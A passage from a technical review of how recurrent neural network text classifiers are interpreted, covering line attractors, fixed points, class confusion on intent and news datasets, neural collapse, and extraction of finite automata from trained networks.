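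When labels are independent, each adds a dimension to the arrangement of slow points. On artificial data, two labels gave a square and three gave a cube, so the general shape is a hypercube. Real data fit this pattern less closely. Networks that tagged comments for admiration, approval and annoyance had slow points mostly in a plane. Aitken and colleagues suspect this was because very few comments had more than one of the labels. For their two-label experiment, they had resampled the data so that all four combinations were equally common.

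Regularisation, here a penalty on the squared size of the weights, can reduce the dimension of these shapes. In networks trained to predict star ratings, the plane shrank to a line and then to a point as the penalty increased, and accuracy fell sharply at each change. The networks with only a point had no mode that could last for a whole review, yet they still did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how.

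For four kinds of news, a stronger penalty flattened the tetrahedron to a square. In 26 of 30 networks, "Sports" and "Business" were at opposite corners, and in the other four "Sports" was opposite "Sci/Tech". The evidence for "Sports" correlated at −0.81 with the evidence for "Business" and at −0.61 with that for "Sci/Tech", the two strongest negative correlations in the data. The shape of the hidden states therefore depends on the labels, the wording of the training texts and the training settings. The architecture can matter too, since update-gate networks seemed to form a square on this task whatever the penalty.

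### "Not good"

A counter that gives every word a fixed weight scores "not good" as the sum of "not" and "good". The Yelp GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied handles the phrase better, and its accuracy fell by about 4% when they shuffled the words of each review. In this GRU, "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line attractor, which changes the effect of the words that follow.

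To find such words, the researchers took the 10,000 most common words in the data and measured how much each one changed J_inp. Most had almost no effect. The largest changes came from obvious modifiers such as "not", "never" and "very", but also from "zero", "two" and "worst". For each modifier they then calculated

w · (J_inp after the modifier − J_inp on the line) x

for 100 positive and 100 negative words x. This is the extra change in the logit when x follows the modifier. After "the" it was close to zero. After "not" it was negative for positive words and positive for negative ones, and after "extremely" it strengthened both kinds.

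After the researchers excluded movement along the line, two directions contained 96.2% of the variance of the states that modifiers produced. Movement in these directions did not show up in the first two principal components of all visited states, because the states spend little time away from the line. A PCA map of this network therefore shows the line attractor clearly but does not show the mechanism for negation. The average memory times in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words, so about 2% and 10% of a modifier's displacement remain after ten words.

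An artificial language allowed a more direct check. One of its words doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the values of the next four. The trained network's state stayed off the line for one step after the doubling word and for four steps after the reversing word.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also used these results to improve a word-count model. They let 400 modifiers change the weights of the words after them, an effect that faded over time, and added similar adjustments for the beginning and end of each review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. The ungated network had no clear set of modifier directions, and shuffling the words made little difference to it.

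The GRU had learned its adjustment for the beginning of a review. Its initial state was a trained vector far from the line, and it strengthened the effect of the first words much as "extremely" would. Removing the part of the initial state in the modifier directions caused 68 more errors on the test reviews, while removing two random directions had no effect. Garcia and colleagues attributed the large early jumps in their trajectories to the lack of earlier information, but a learned emphasis on opening words could also contribute in some networks.

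### Networks that always receive input

Each word updates the network's state differently. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes an input-driven network as a sequence of maps, one for each input. Each map has its own fixed points. If the example network receives "great" repeatedly, its state settles at (0.97, 0.50). With "awful" it settles at (−0.95, 0.50), and with no input it settles at (0, 0). A real review never repeats a word enough times in a row for the state to settle.

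For the sentiment networks, zero input is still a reasonable choice. The average word vector was very close to zero, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results when they linearised around that vector instead of zero. Most words in a review are also nearly neutral, so between strong words the state behaves roughly as it would without input. But F is nonlinear, so the average effect of many different words can differ from the effect of an average word. Zero-input slow points are therefore better for describing how the network stores evidence than how it responds to a particular word.

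Setting the whole input to zero is a poor choice for a fixed-point search when part of the input never switches off. In *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, Triplett and Kay (2026) trained networks to answer a question, such as whether A causes B, from observations of which variables were active. The question stayed on as an input throughout, so they left it on during the search and set only the observations to zero.

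Three variables allow six questions about whether one variable causes another, and each question had its own approximate line attractor, with a largest eigenvalue of about 1. Seeing A and C active together supports the claim that A causes C but counts against the claim that A causes B. The network handled both cases with the same weights because the question changed the left eigenvectors, which reversed the observation's effect. A fixed-point search with the question input set to zero could not have separated the six lines.

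Fixed points can also be unstable. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks trained to track both the last symbol and the time of day. The trained networks had one unstable fixed point for each symbol, and the hidden state circled that point while the symbol stayed constant. In text classification, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) found both stable fixed points and saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others.

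### When input changes the attractor

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) reexamined a well-known line attractor from neuroscience. The network has 100 units and two sensory inputs, and a context signal indicates which input it should judge as positive or negative. A 2013 study had explained the network's decision with a line of slow points.

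Marraffa and colleagues found one stable fixed point near the network's starting states when the sensory inputs were off. The apparent line was a curve along which the state moved slowly towards this point. With a sensory input on, the curve had two stable fixed points, one for each answer, and an unstable one between them. States on opposite sides of the unstable point moved to different answers. Changing the input shifted the unstable point along the curve, so that the starting state fell on the side of the correct answer. An analysis without sensory input would find only the single stable point and miss the two that correspond to the answers.

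The researchers described movement along the curve with a single equation, a fifth-degree polynomial, instead of 100. Its predictions of the full network's trajectories had a mean error of about 3%. The equation assumes that the input stays constant, possibly with some noise around its mean, so it does not apply directly to a text in which every word is different.

Marraffa and colleagues also object to slow points in general, because the threshold is subjective and a linear approximation is strictly valid only around a true fixed point. At a slow point, the state still moves slightly on its own, and the linear formula leaves that movement out. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo anticipated part of this objection by requiring the movement to be much smaller than the linear term. This requirement justifies the formula for one step, but the omitted movement can still add up over a long review.

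A line of exact fixed points would be fragile, because an eigenvalue of exactly 1 requires finely tuned weights. A small change to them usually leaves slow drift along the line. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) explains why an approximate line survives. If, everywhere along the line, states approach it much faster than they drift along it, a small change in the weights shifts the line by a similarly small amount. The network's memory is more sensitive to such changes than the line's shape is. If a change lowers the slowest eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.99, the line may look the same on a map, but the share of early evidence left after 175 words falls from 84% to 17%.

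Some architectures make slow drift easier to learn. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports on networks in which units scale down one another's activity. When the networks had to remember a location before an eye movement, nearly all their fixed points were marginal, meaning the state neither returned nor moved away along the curve. This held across random starts and network sizes.

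### Following a moving fixed point

Another option is to recalculate the fixed point at every step. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) does this for the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that examines one image over 50 internal steps. The network has 4,096 units and a separate memory that records which units have been active together. Holding the image, this memory and the recent history constant turns each step into an ordinary map. For 256 images, the search converged on a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases.

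All these points were attracting, and the median size of the largest eigenvalue was 0.15. The state could therefore move most of the way to the fixed point in one step, but by then the memory had changed and the fixed point had moved. On average the state was 5.9 away from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 away from the current one. Hannagan notes that this lag follows largely from the strong attraction. Untrained versions of the network also had attracting fixed points, so finding them in a trained network is not by itself evidence of learning.

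In a sentiment network, the hidden state itself holds the memory. If the slowest eigenvalue stays near 0.999 while the network reads, the state moves only about a thousandth of the way to the fixed point along that direction before the next word arrives. A moving fixed point would then poorly predict the state's position on the line, though it could still describe the faster directions.

Hannagan's results also show a weakness of memory times. Every eigenvalue was below 1 in size, but the update could still briefly stretch some displacements, typically by a factor of up to 3.2. In a two-unit example, the first unit becomes half its old value plus three times the second unit's, and the second becomes half its old value. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which gives a memory time of 1.4 words. But the displacement (0, 1) becomes (3, 0.5) after one step and (3, 0.25) after two before it begins to shrink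 substantially. If the readout depends on the first unit, a word can have its largest effect on the prediction after its memory time has passed.

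## Where the classes become confused

When a classifier has several classes, points of different colours usually mix somewhere on the map of its hidden states. The network may be close to a tie between two classes there, or it may have little evidence for any class. If the colours stand for the true classes, the mixed area may contain texts that the network confidently assigned to the wrong class. The states may also lie far apart in the full space and overlap only in the projection.

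Two numbers help to tell these situations apart. The margin is the highest class probability minus the second highest. The entropy measures how evenly the output spreads the probability over all K classes:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and ln K if all K classes are equally probable. For five classes, ln K is 1.61.

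| Situation | Class probabilities | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie between two classes | (0.45, 0.43, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| Uncertainty among all classes | (0.24, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19) | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| Confident error, if the first class is correct | (0.03, 0.94, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Overlap from the projection, two states on one spot | (0.94, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.03, 0.94, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.91 for both | 0.30 for both |

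The near tie and the general uncertainty both have small margins, but their entropies differ clearly. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of classes, which is about 3.0 for the near tie and 5.0 for the general uncertainty. The near tie's number is 3 rather than 2 because the other three classes share 12% of the probability. The near-tie state lies close to a single border, with a logit difference of only 0.05 between its top two classes. In the state with general uncertainty, the top class leads each of the other four by the same logit difference, 0.23.

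A confident error has the same margin and entropy as a confident correct answer, so identifying one requires the true label. A researcher can tell whether an overlap comes from the projection by checking whether the states are still neighbours in the full space.

### Five kinds of business news

Garcia and colleagues found both kinds of uncertainty and a confident error in their classifier for Reuters articles. They kept the five most frequent of the collection's more than 40 topics: company earnings, acquisitions, currency markets (labelled "money-fx"), crude oil and grain. The network had one LSTM layer and was 93% accurate on the test set. Among the 500 articles on the map, it did well on earnings, acquisitions and money-fx, but it assigned most of the grain and crude-oil articles to money-fx.

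High overall accuracy can hide such a failure because grain and crude oil are rare in the sample. If 30 of the 500 articles were about these two topics and the network misclassified all of them, its accuracy could still reach 94%. Rarity cannot fully explain the failure, though, because money-fx articles were also much less frequent than those on earnings and acquisitions.

A confusion matrix shows which classes are confused by counting the articles for each pair of true and predicted classes. The hidden-state map also shows where the states of these articles lie, but it colours each state only by its most likely class, so a state with a probability of 0.24 for money-fx gets the same blue as one with 0.94. A single colour scale works for film reviews because their output is one number. With five classes, the output has four independent numbers, and one colour per point can't represent them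 all.

Garcia and colleagues added a heatmap for each selected article, with one row per class and one column per word. A cell is more opaque when the expected prediction for its class is higher. Two nearly tied classes have similarly opaque rows, and all five rows are pale when there is general uncertainty. A strip below the heatmap shows the leading class at each step.

Garcia and colleagues examined three articles that the network classified correctly. In one, about earnings, the network did not favour any class until step 15. The expected prediction then moved towards earnings and changed little after step 20. They infer that the words between these steps were enough for the decision. However, the first steps would look just as flat if the program had padded the beginning of a short article, so the heatmap should mark where the text starts before anyone interprets the delay. The trajectory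 of another article ran along the border between earnings and acquisitions, and the heatmap showed both classes well above the others.

In the remaining article, all five classes stayed nearly equal, with money-fx slightly ahead at the end. The article's hidden states lay among others with the same predicted class, so the prediction looked secure on the map, but the heatmap showed that it was not. Garcia and colleagues expect the network to misclassify many articles with similar outputs.

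Two misclassified earnings articles show the same contrast. The network never distinguished the first from the other four topics, and its trajectory stayed mostly in the money-fx region. For the second, the network favoured the correct class only at the beginning and then became fairly certain of acquisitions. The researchers suggest that earnings articles contain more digits and acquisition articles more continuous text, which might have misled the network. They also point out that an article sometimes fits more than one topic. In that case, a near tie may be a reasonable output, and the problem is that the article has only one label.

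When Garcia and colleagues coloured the states by true class and made those of correctly classified articles more transparent, many grain and crude-oil states stood out at the top of the map, in the money-fx region. Money-fx may work as a default. When evidence is weak, the logits are close together, so a slightly larger constant for one class can make it win in all such cases. The two articles with five-way uncertainty fit this explanation but are too few to establish it. The entropies of the misclassified grain and crude-oil articles would be better evidence. Values near 1.61 would suggest a default, while low values would mean that the network classifies these articles as currency news with some confidence.

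The predicted classes come from the readout in the full space, so the projection did not create these errors. However, it leaves the arrangement of the states in that space uncertain. If grain and crude-oil states form separate groups on the wrong side of a border, a better readout could correct many of the errors. If they are mixed in with money-fx states, correcting the errors would require different hidden states.

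### Seven balanced intents

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* measures the groups and the readout separately. It extends a 2024 conference paper by Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*. Intent detection means classifying a request to a digital assistant by its purpose, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. The researchers first trained ungated networks, LSTMs and GRUs on SNIPS, a collection of 14,484 requests divided almost equally among seven intents.

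They measured separation with the silhouette. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its own group, and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 1 and b is 4, s is 0.75. If a is 2 and b is 1, the state is closer to the other group than to its own, and s is −0.5. A map's score is the average of s over all states, and the researchers regard a score above 0.5 as a sign of good separation.

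Across nine networks with 12 to 20 hidden units, the final states of the requests scored between 0.72 and 0.81. All the states, including those from the middle of requests, scored about 0.5. This lower score is expected because every request starts from the same state and its first words may fit several intents.

These scores have a limitation. The researchers used k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of compact groups, and set the number to seven. The silhouette then measured how well the seven groups were separated, but not whether each contained a single intent. The alignment of the groups with the readout is better evidence for that. For a readout vector r and the centre c of a group, the cosine similarity is

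cos(r, c) = r·c / (|r| |c|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a GRU with 16 units, each of the seven readout vectors pointed towards a different group, with a similarity above 0.9. The average similarities for the nine networks ranged from 0.93 to 0.96, which corresponds to angles of about 16 to 22 degrees.

Other kinds of networks show this alignment too. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified classifier in which the final hidden state of every training example can be placed freely, as long as the states and readout vectors are not too long on average. If each class has the same number of examples, the loss is lowest when all the states of a class lie at one point, exactly in the direction of its readout vector, and the classes are evenly spaced. Image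 classifiers approach this arrangement, called neural collapse, when training continues long after they fit the training data. The SNIPS networks were trained only until validation accuracy stopped improving, so they probably reach it only partly.

The group centres were also at similar distances from the starting state. In the GRU with 16 units, the average distance was 4.75 (standard deviation 0.56), and the average group radius was 0.75. The ratio of distance to radius is more trustworthy than the distances. If the starting state is zero and all 16 units stay between −1 and 1, no state can be more than 4 away from it, so the study must have used a different reference point, scale or activation function.

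The SNIPS states needed fewer than the N − 1 = 6 dimensions that the simplex result predicts for seven unrelated classes. In networks with 20 hidden units and word vectors of length 10, four principal components covered 95% of the variance for the GRU and the ungated network, and five did so for the LSTM. The number changed with the size of the hidden layer and of the word vectors. Needing fewer than six dimensions is consistent with the geometry of the readout, since seven classes can fit even in a plane if their readout vectors point in seven directions around a circle. Six dimensions are necessary only to put all seven classes at equal angles to one another.

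### Fewer stable points than intents

The researchers looked for fixed points at zero input, starting from more than 25,000 states that the network had reached while processing the test requests. They found isolated points, some stable and others saddles, whereas earlier studies of sentiment and news classifiers had found lines and triangles of slow points.

| Network | Hidden units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with several |
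|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Ungated | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues report that, in the GRU with 10 units, a saddle with one unstable direction lies between each pair of stable points. The network has five stable points and only six such saddles, so this can be true only of neighbouring pairs. States on one side of such a saddle move to one stable point, and states on the other side move to its neighbour. The saddles were closer to the centre of the map than the stable points were, and the saddle with two unstable directions was the closest.

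None of these networks had a separate stable point for each of the seven intents. If the GRU with 16 units has only the three stable points in the table, and its state always settles at one of them, it would make at most three different predictions after running long enough without words. But requests to an assistant are short, and the readout uses the state after the last word, before it has settled.

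The 2026 study suggests that requests pass through a hierarchy of saddles on the way to their final group. Testing this would require measuring how close the trajectories come to the saddles. The 2024 paper left the role of the fixed points to future work. The saddles are also fixed points of the update at zero input, whereas each word of a real request changes the update.

### Rare intents in flight enquiries

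The researchers then turned to ATIS, a collection of 5,871 enquiries about air travel, nearly 74% of which have the intent "flight". The analysis covers the 16 of its 26 intents that occur in both the training and the test data. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of the test sentences with these intents correctly. Always answering "flight" would have been correct for 71% of them, so the GRU's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

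The F1 score is more informative for individual intents. It combines precision, the share of the network's answers for an intent that are correct, with recall, the share of that intent's sentences that the network finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The "flight" intent, which had 3,666 training sentences, scored 0.97, while "meal", which had six, scored 0.00, and the network labelled none of the six "meal" test sentences correctly. The unweighted average over the 16 intents is 0.69.

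On the map, the frequent intents formed large separate groups, and most of the rare ones merged into one dense area. K-means would not have divided that area sensibly, so the researchers calculated the silhouette from the true labels this time, and the ATIS scores are therefore not directly comparable with those for SNIPS. They combined the silhouette with the alignment between each intent's readout vector and the centre of its final states, and described four patterns.

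| Pattern | Intents | F1 | Silhouette | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated and aligned | flight, airfare, ground service, airline, abbreviation | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Neither separated nor aligned | meal, distance, city, flight and airfare | 0.00 to 0.56 | −0.21 to 0.03 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Separated but poorly aligned | flight number | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Aligned but poorly separated | aircraft, airport, capacity, flight time | 0.71 to 1.00 | −0.13 to 0.31 | 0.80 to 0.94 |

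The "flight number" intent seems to have a usable group of states but a bad readout. Its states lay well apart from those of other intents, but its readout vector pointed about 55 degrees away from the centre of the group. The network was right every time it gave a sentence this label, but it found only two of the eight "flight number" sentences.

Intents can be aligned but poorly separated because the silhouette depends on distances in every direction, whereas classification depends only on the directions in which the logits differ. A negative silhouette means that an intent's states are on average closer to another group than to their own. In the three-unit network used earlier, P and Q, the two states of class A, are 1.8 apart, but R, from class B, is only 0.4 from P. P and Q have an average silhouette of −0.38, yet the readout classifies all three states correctly.

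### Do the patterns explain the errors?

The study presents the four patterns as a mechanistic explanation. The patterns narrow down where to look for the cause of an error, but several results show that the two measurements cannot account for the F1 scores.

"Quantity" has a silhouette of 0.77 and an alignment of 0.88, about as good as those of "ground service", but its F1 score is only 0.55. The network correctly labeled all three test sentences for this intent but also gave the label to about five sentences from other intents. Both measurements describe only the states of an intent's own sentences, so they don't account for sentences from other intents that end up in its decision region. "Ground fare" and "capacity" both have weak separation and an alignment of 0.80, but "ground fare" has an F1 score of 0.53 and "capacity" has 0.86. The researchers acknowledge that "quantity" and "ground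 fare" fit none of the patterns.

*Bias in Intent Detection* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2025) suggests measuring bias by how final states group together and how they align with readout vectors. These measures call for caution, because an intent like "quantity" would pass both tests.

Alignment is also an incomplete description of the readout. Suppose the centre of a group is (1, 0), the correct readout vector is (1, 0) and a competing one is (2, 2). The correct vector has an alignment of 1 and the competitor 0.71. But if the constants are zero, the logits are 1 and 2, so the competitor wins because it is longer. This is a realistic concern for rare classes. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that in image classifiers trained on unbalanced data, classes with more training examples had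 longer readout vectors. For a misclassified sentence, it would be more informative to calculate the logit difference between the predicted and correct intents and check how much of it comes from the constants, lengths and directions.

Part of the apparent merging may come from the projection. The ATIS measurements used the nine principal components that cover 95% of the variance, while the readout uses all 64 units. The six "meal" sentences make up less than 1% of the test set. If their final states lay one unit away from all the others along a separate axis, they would add only about 0.007 to the variance of the final states. Principal component analysis could easily drop that axis, even though a readout could use it to recognise all six sentences. For SNIPS, the silhouettes in the full and reduced spaces differed by at most 0.04, but its intents were all of similar size. Repeating the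 ATIS calculation with all 64 units would show how much of the merging remains without the projection.

The role of class imbalance is also less certain than the study suggests. "Airport" and "distance" each had 20 training sentences, but their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.33. Wording may matter as much as frequency, and sentences labelled "flight and airfare" would probably lie between two other intents even with plenty of data. ATIS also covers a single subject and has a different number of intents from SNIPS, and the networks trained on the two datasets differed in size and training settings. A cleaner experiment would remove most of the training sentences for some SNIPS intents and keep everything else the same.

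Theory suggests that class imbalance does harm. In the simplified classifier of Fang and colleagues, the readout vectors of rare classes move closer together as the ratio of large to small class sizes grows. Above a certain ratio the vectors become identical, so the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities, whatever the input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse, and they observed it in image classifiers trained with fewer examples of some of the ten classes.

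*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) derives a sharp threshold at which the hidden states of the rare classes also merge into one point, but the threshold depends on the training settings. According to *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), the readout vectors of the rare classes merge completely only at ratios above 1,000 when there is a small penalty on the weights, and at no finite ratio when there is no penalty. The ratio between "flight" and "meal" is 611, and the ATIS study mentions dropout (switching off random units during training) but no weight penalty, so the theory does not clearly predict a full collapse there. Measuring the angles between the readout vectors of the rare intents would test this directly, because minority collapse would bring them close to zero.

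Whether the hidden states or the readout cause the errors is a question for an intervention. Kang and colleagues kept the hidden layers of their image classifiers fixed and retrained only the readout, drawing every class equally often. In another version, they left the directions of the readout vectors unchanged and shortened the long ones by dividing each vector by a power of its own length:

r̃ = r / |r|^τ

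With τ = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 1 become 2 and 1. Both changes improved the recognition of rare classes, so the hidden states must have contained information that the original readout did not use. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that retraining the readout still helps after training with a loss that already accounts for class size. It also notes that such methods can change calibration, so the margins and entropies must be recalculated afterwards.

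Repeating the experiment on ATIS would test whether the patterns locate the fault correctly. If they do, a retrained readout should recover many "flight number" sentences and few of those labelled "distance" or "city". The result for "meal" would mean little, because a readout with 64 weights and a constant for each intent can probably fit six training sentences however their hidden states are arranged, and only six test sentences are available to check whether it generalizes.

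## Grouping states into discrete regions

A trajectory shows how one text moves through the hidden-state space. To summarise how thousands of texts move, researchers divide the space into a limited number of regions and treat each region as one state of a simple machine. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the full space into regions, with a grid or a clustering method.
2. Label each region with the output that the readout most often gives there.
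3. Count how often successive hidden states lead from each region to each other region.
4. Draw the regions as nodes and the frequent transitions as arrows.

If 1,000 steps begin in a neutral region and 150 of them end in a positive one, the arrow from the neutral region to the positive one has a frequency of 0.15. When each input always leads from a given region to the same next region, the graph is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and one transition per state and input. A reader can run it by hand without the network.

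### A grid over the hidden units

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units this gives q^N cells, so eight units have 256 cells at q = 2 and 100 million at q = 10. The search visits only the cells that the network reaches, so most are never used. It starts in the cell containing the initial hidden state, feeds the network each possible symbol and records the cell each one leads to. Every new cell becomes a state of the automaton, and the first hidden state found in it represents the whole cell from then on. The search ends when no symbol leads to a new cell.

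In their worked example, a network with two units accepts strings of 0s and 1s unless they contain three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the search reaches six. A standard algorithm then merges automaton states that behave identically. Four states are enough for this language: one each for zero, one and two 0s at the end of the string so far, and one for strings that have already failed. Merging can remove the redundant states created by a grid that is too fine, but it can't correct a grid that is too coarse, because hidden states in the same cell are already treated as one state.

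Different grids can produce different automata. Omlin and Giles used q = 3, 6 and 8 to extract three automata from one network. All three classified the training strings correctly but disagreed on other strings. They recommend choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training data. To test this rule, they trained networks with eight units on strings from a random ten-state automaton. The table shows the average errors on random strings of length 100.

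| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 700 | 7.07% | 1.35% | 3.24% |
| 300 | 26.23% | 12.00% | 19.84% |

The extracted automata performed better than the networks they came from. This is useful for learning the language, but it is a problem for explaining the networks because the automata don't behave exactly as the networks do.

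### Fidelity

The fidelity of an extracted machine A is the share of M new sequences on which its output matches that of the network R:

fidelity = (1/M) × Σ_n [A(x_n) = R(x_n)]

True labels are not used. With two classes, the automaton and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. In the first row of the table, they must therefore disagree on about 4.6% of the strings, and the network is wrong on nearly all of these. The automaton thus reproduces almost none of the network's failures on long strings, so it is little help in explaining them.

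Using more regions usually raises fidelity but makes the graph harder to read. For example, an automaton that matches brackets nested up to depth D needs D + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to D and one for strings that have failed, so no finite number of states can handle every depth.

### Equal outputs now, different outputs later

Merging all hidden states that have the same expected prediction works for some networks, such as one that reports whether a string contains an even number of 1s. If two strings both have an even count or both have an odd count, they will still get the same answer after the same symbols are added to each, so the two decision regions are also the two states of the automaton.

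For brackets it fails. Suppose a network accepts a string only if every bracket has a partner.

| String so far | Output now | Output after adding ")" | Output after adding "))" |
|---|---|---|---|
| | accept | reject | reject |
| ( | reject | accept | reject |
| (( | reject | reject | accept |
| ) | reject | reject | reject |

The last three strings have the same output now, but a machine that merged their states could not reliably give the right output after the next closing bracket. Two states are equivalent only if they give the same outputs for every possible continuation. The difference between "(" and "((" can lie entirely in directions that don't affect the readout, so a map coloured by expected prediction may not show it.

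A researcher can show that two states differ by finding one continuation that gives different outputs, but can't prove by testing that they are equivalent, because nobody can test every continuation and an untested one might give different outputs.

### Splitting a region only when necessary

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build this test into the extraction. They use Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from the classifications of strings it selects. Here the trained network classifies these strings. L* then builds the smallest automaton that fits the results, and the program compares it with a rough division of the hidden-state space that begins as a single region.

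Suppose "(" and "((" lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. The program finds a continuation that separates the two automaton states, such as ")", and runs "()" and "(()" through the network. If the network contradicts the automaton on either string, L* uses that string as a counterexample to revise the automaton. If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the region has wrongly merged two states, and the program splits it in two with a curved border. The first split is much coarser and cuts the space along up to ten units at once, because otherwise the comparison tends to end too early. The process stops when the automaton and the division agree, or when time runs out. Even if they agree, both could differ from the network on a string the program never tried.

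Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and brackets nested up to depth 11. Each counterexample typically extended the automaton by one level of nesting, and both extractions reached depth 8. The automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. This was a fair test because the extraction had used at most two of those strings as starting examples. When counterexamples came from random strings instead of the comparison, the GRU's automaton reached only depth 2 and agreed on 87.12%. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that only roughly matched brackets to depth 3. On networks trained on other languages, extraction using a grid with q = 2 often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

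The search also found errors in networks that seemed perfect. One LSTM recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extraction failed on this network. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L* relies on there being a small automaton that matches the network exactly, and every irregularity in the network's behaviour adds states.

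Another approach starts with many states and merges those that appear compatible. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) report faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages over 0 and 1. They also report that results improve when the extraction has more data. Weiss and colleagues had also recovered all seven, in under two seconds each. These languages need at most five states, so the results are little evidence of how either method would handle film reviews.

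### DeepSeer

For ordinary text, an automaton can only approximate the network. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) saves the hidden states from all training texts, reduces them to 20 dimensions with PCA and groups them into 40 clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the distribution of states as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. A grid over the same 20 dimensions would have 2^20 cells, or about a million, even with only two intervals per dimension, and new states could fall outside its range.

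The tool draws the clusters as a graph, with each node coloured by its most common prediction and linked to the words that most often lead there. In a network for detecting toxic comments, one node is linked to "stupid" and "idiot". The expected prediction was negative on 39,948 visits to this node and positive on 5,046, so the node's colour matches the expected prediction on 89% of visits.

With 40 clusters, the fidelity on test data was 99.88% for toxic comments, 97.04% for insincere questions on Quora and 85.59% for news in four categories. Fewer clusters lowered it, and more than 40 hardly raised it. About 92% of the training comments in the toxicity data were positive, so even a graph with a single positive node would probably score around 92% there. For news, the graph disagreed with the network on 14.4% of the articles, while the network was wrong on only 12.3%. An explanation based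 on the graph may therefore describe a decision that the network did not make when it misclassified an article.

The measure also seems to ignore the transitions between clusters. The stored abstraction consists of only the PCA and the mixture model, so a new text has to pass through the network before the tool can assign its hidden states to clusters. Agreement then depends on the label of the last cluster, so dividing the states into the network's own decision regions, one per class, would score 100%. A stricter test would run the graph alone, following the most common transition for each word. That requires a table with an entry for every pair of cluster and word. With 40 clusters and 10,000 words, the table has 400,000 entries, many of them never observed.

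Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeer with 28 graduate students. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time by fitting a linear model around it. Each participant explored a network for 30 minutes and then had 10 minutes to explain five of its errors.

| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network, total | 53 | 21 |
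| Reasonable explanations for the five errors, average | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words wrongly blamed for the errors, average | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, median on a scale of 7 | 5 | 4 |

One DeepSeer user noticed that "football" had moved an article to a sports state, but "UK" then moved it to a world-news state, where it stayed. No LIME user described an error in terms of such a sequence.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Two of the researchers decided which explanations counted as reasonable after inspecting the hidden states and the training data, the same evidence that DeepSeer displays. The study also didn't measure the graph's effect separately from that of the tool's other features. All 14 DeepSeer users found the expected predictions after each word useful, while 11 found the graph useful and four found it at least slightly overwhelming. Testing a version without the graph would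 show how much the regions contribute.

Readers can easily infer too much from a graph, as the paper's usage example shows. In it, a hypothetical developer suspects that the toxicity network has learned to treat "quarters" as a positive word, because 27 of the 28 training comments that contain it are positive. But 92% of all the comments are positive, so about 26 of every 28 would be positive on average.

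### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1994) argued in *Fool's Gold* that an extracted machine may reflect how the observer divided the state space more than it reflects the network.

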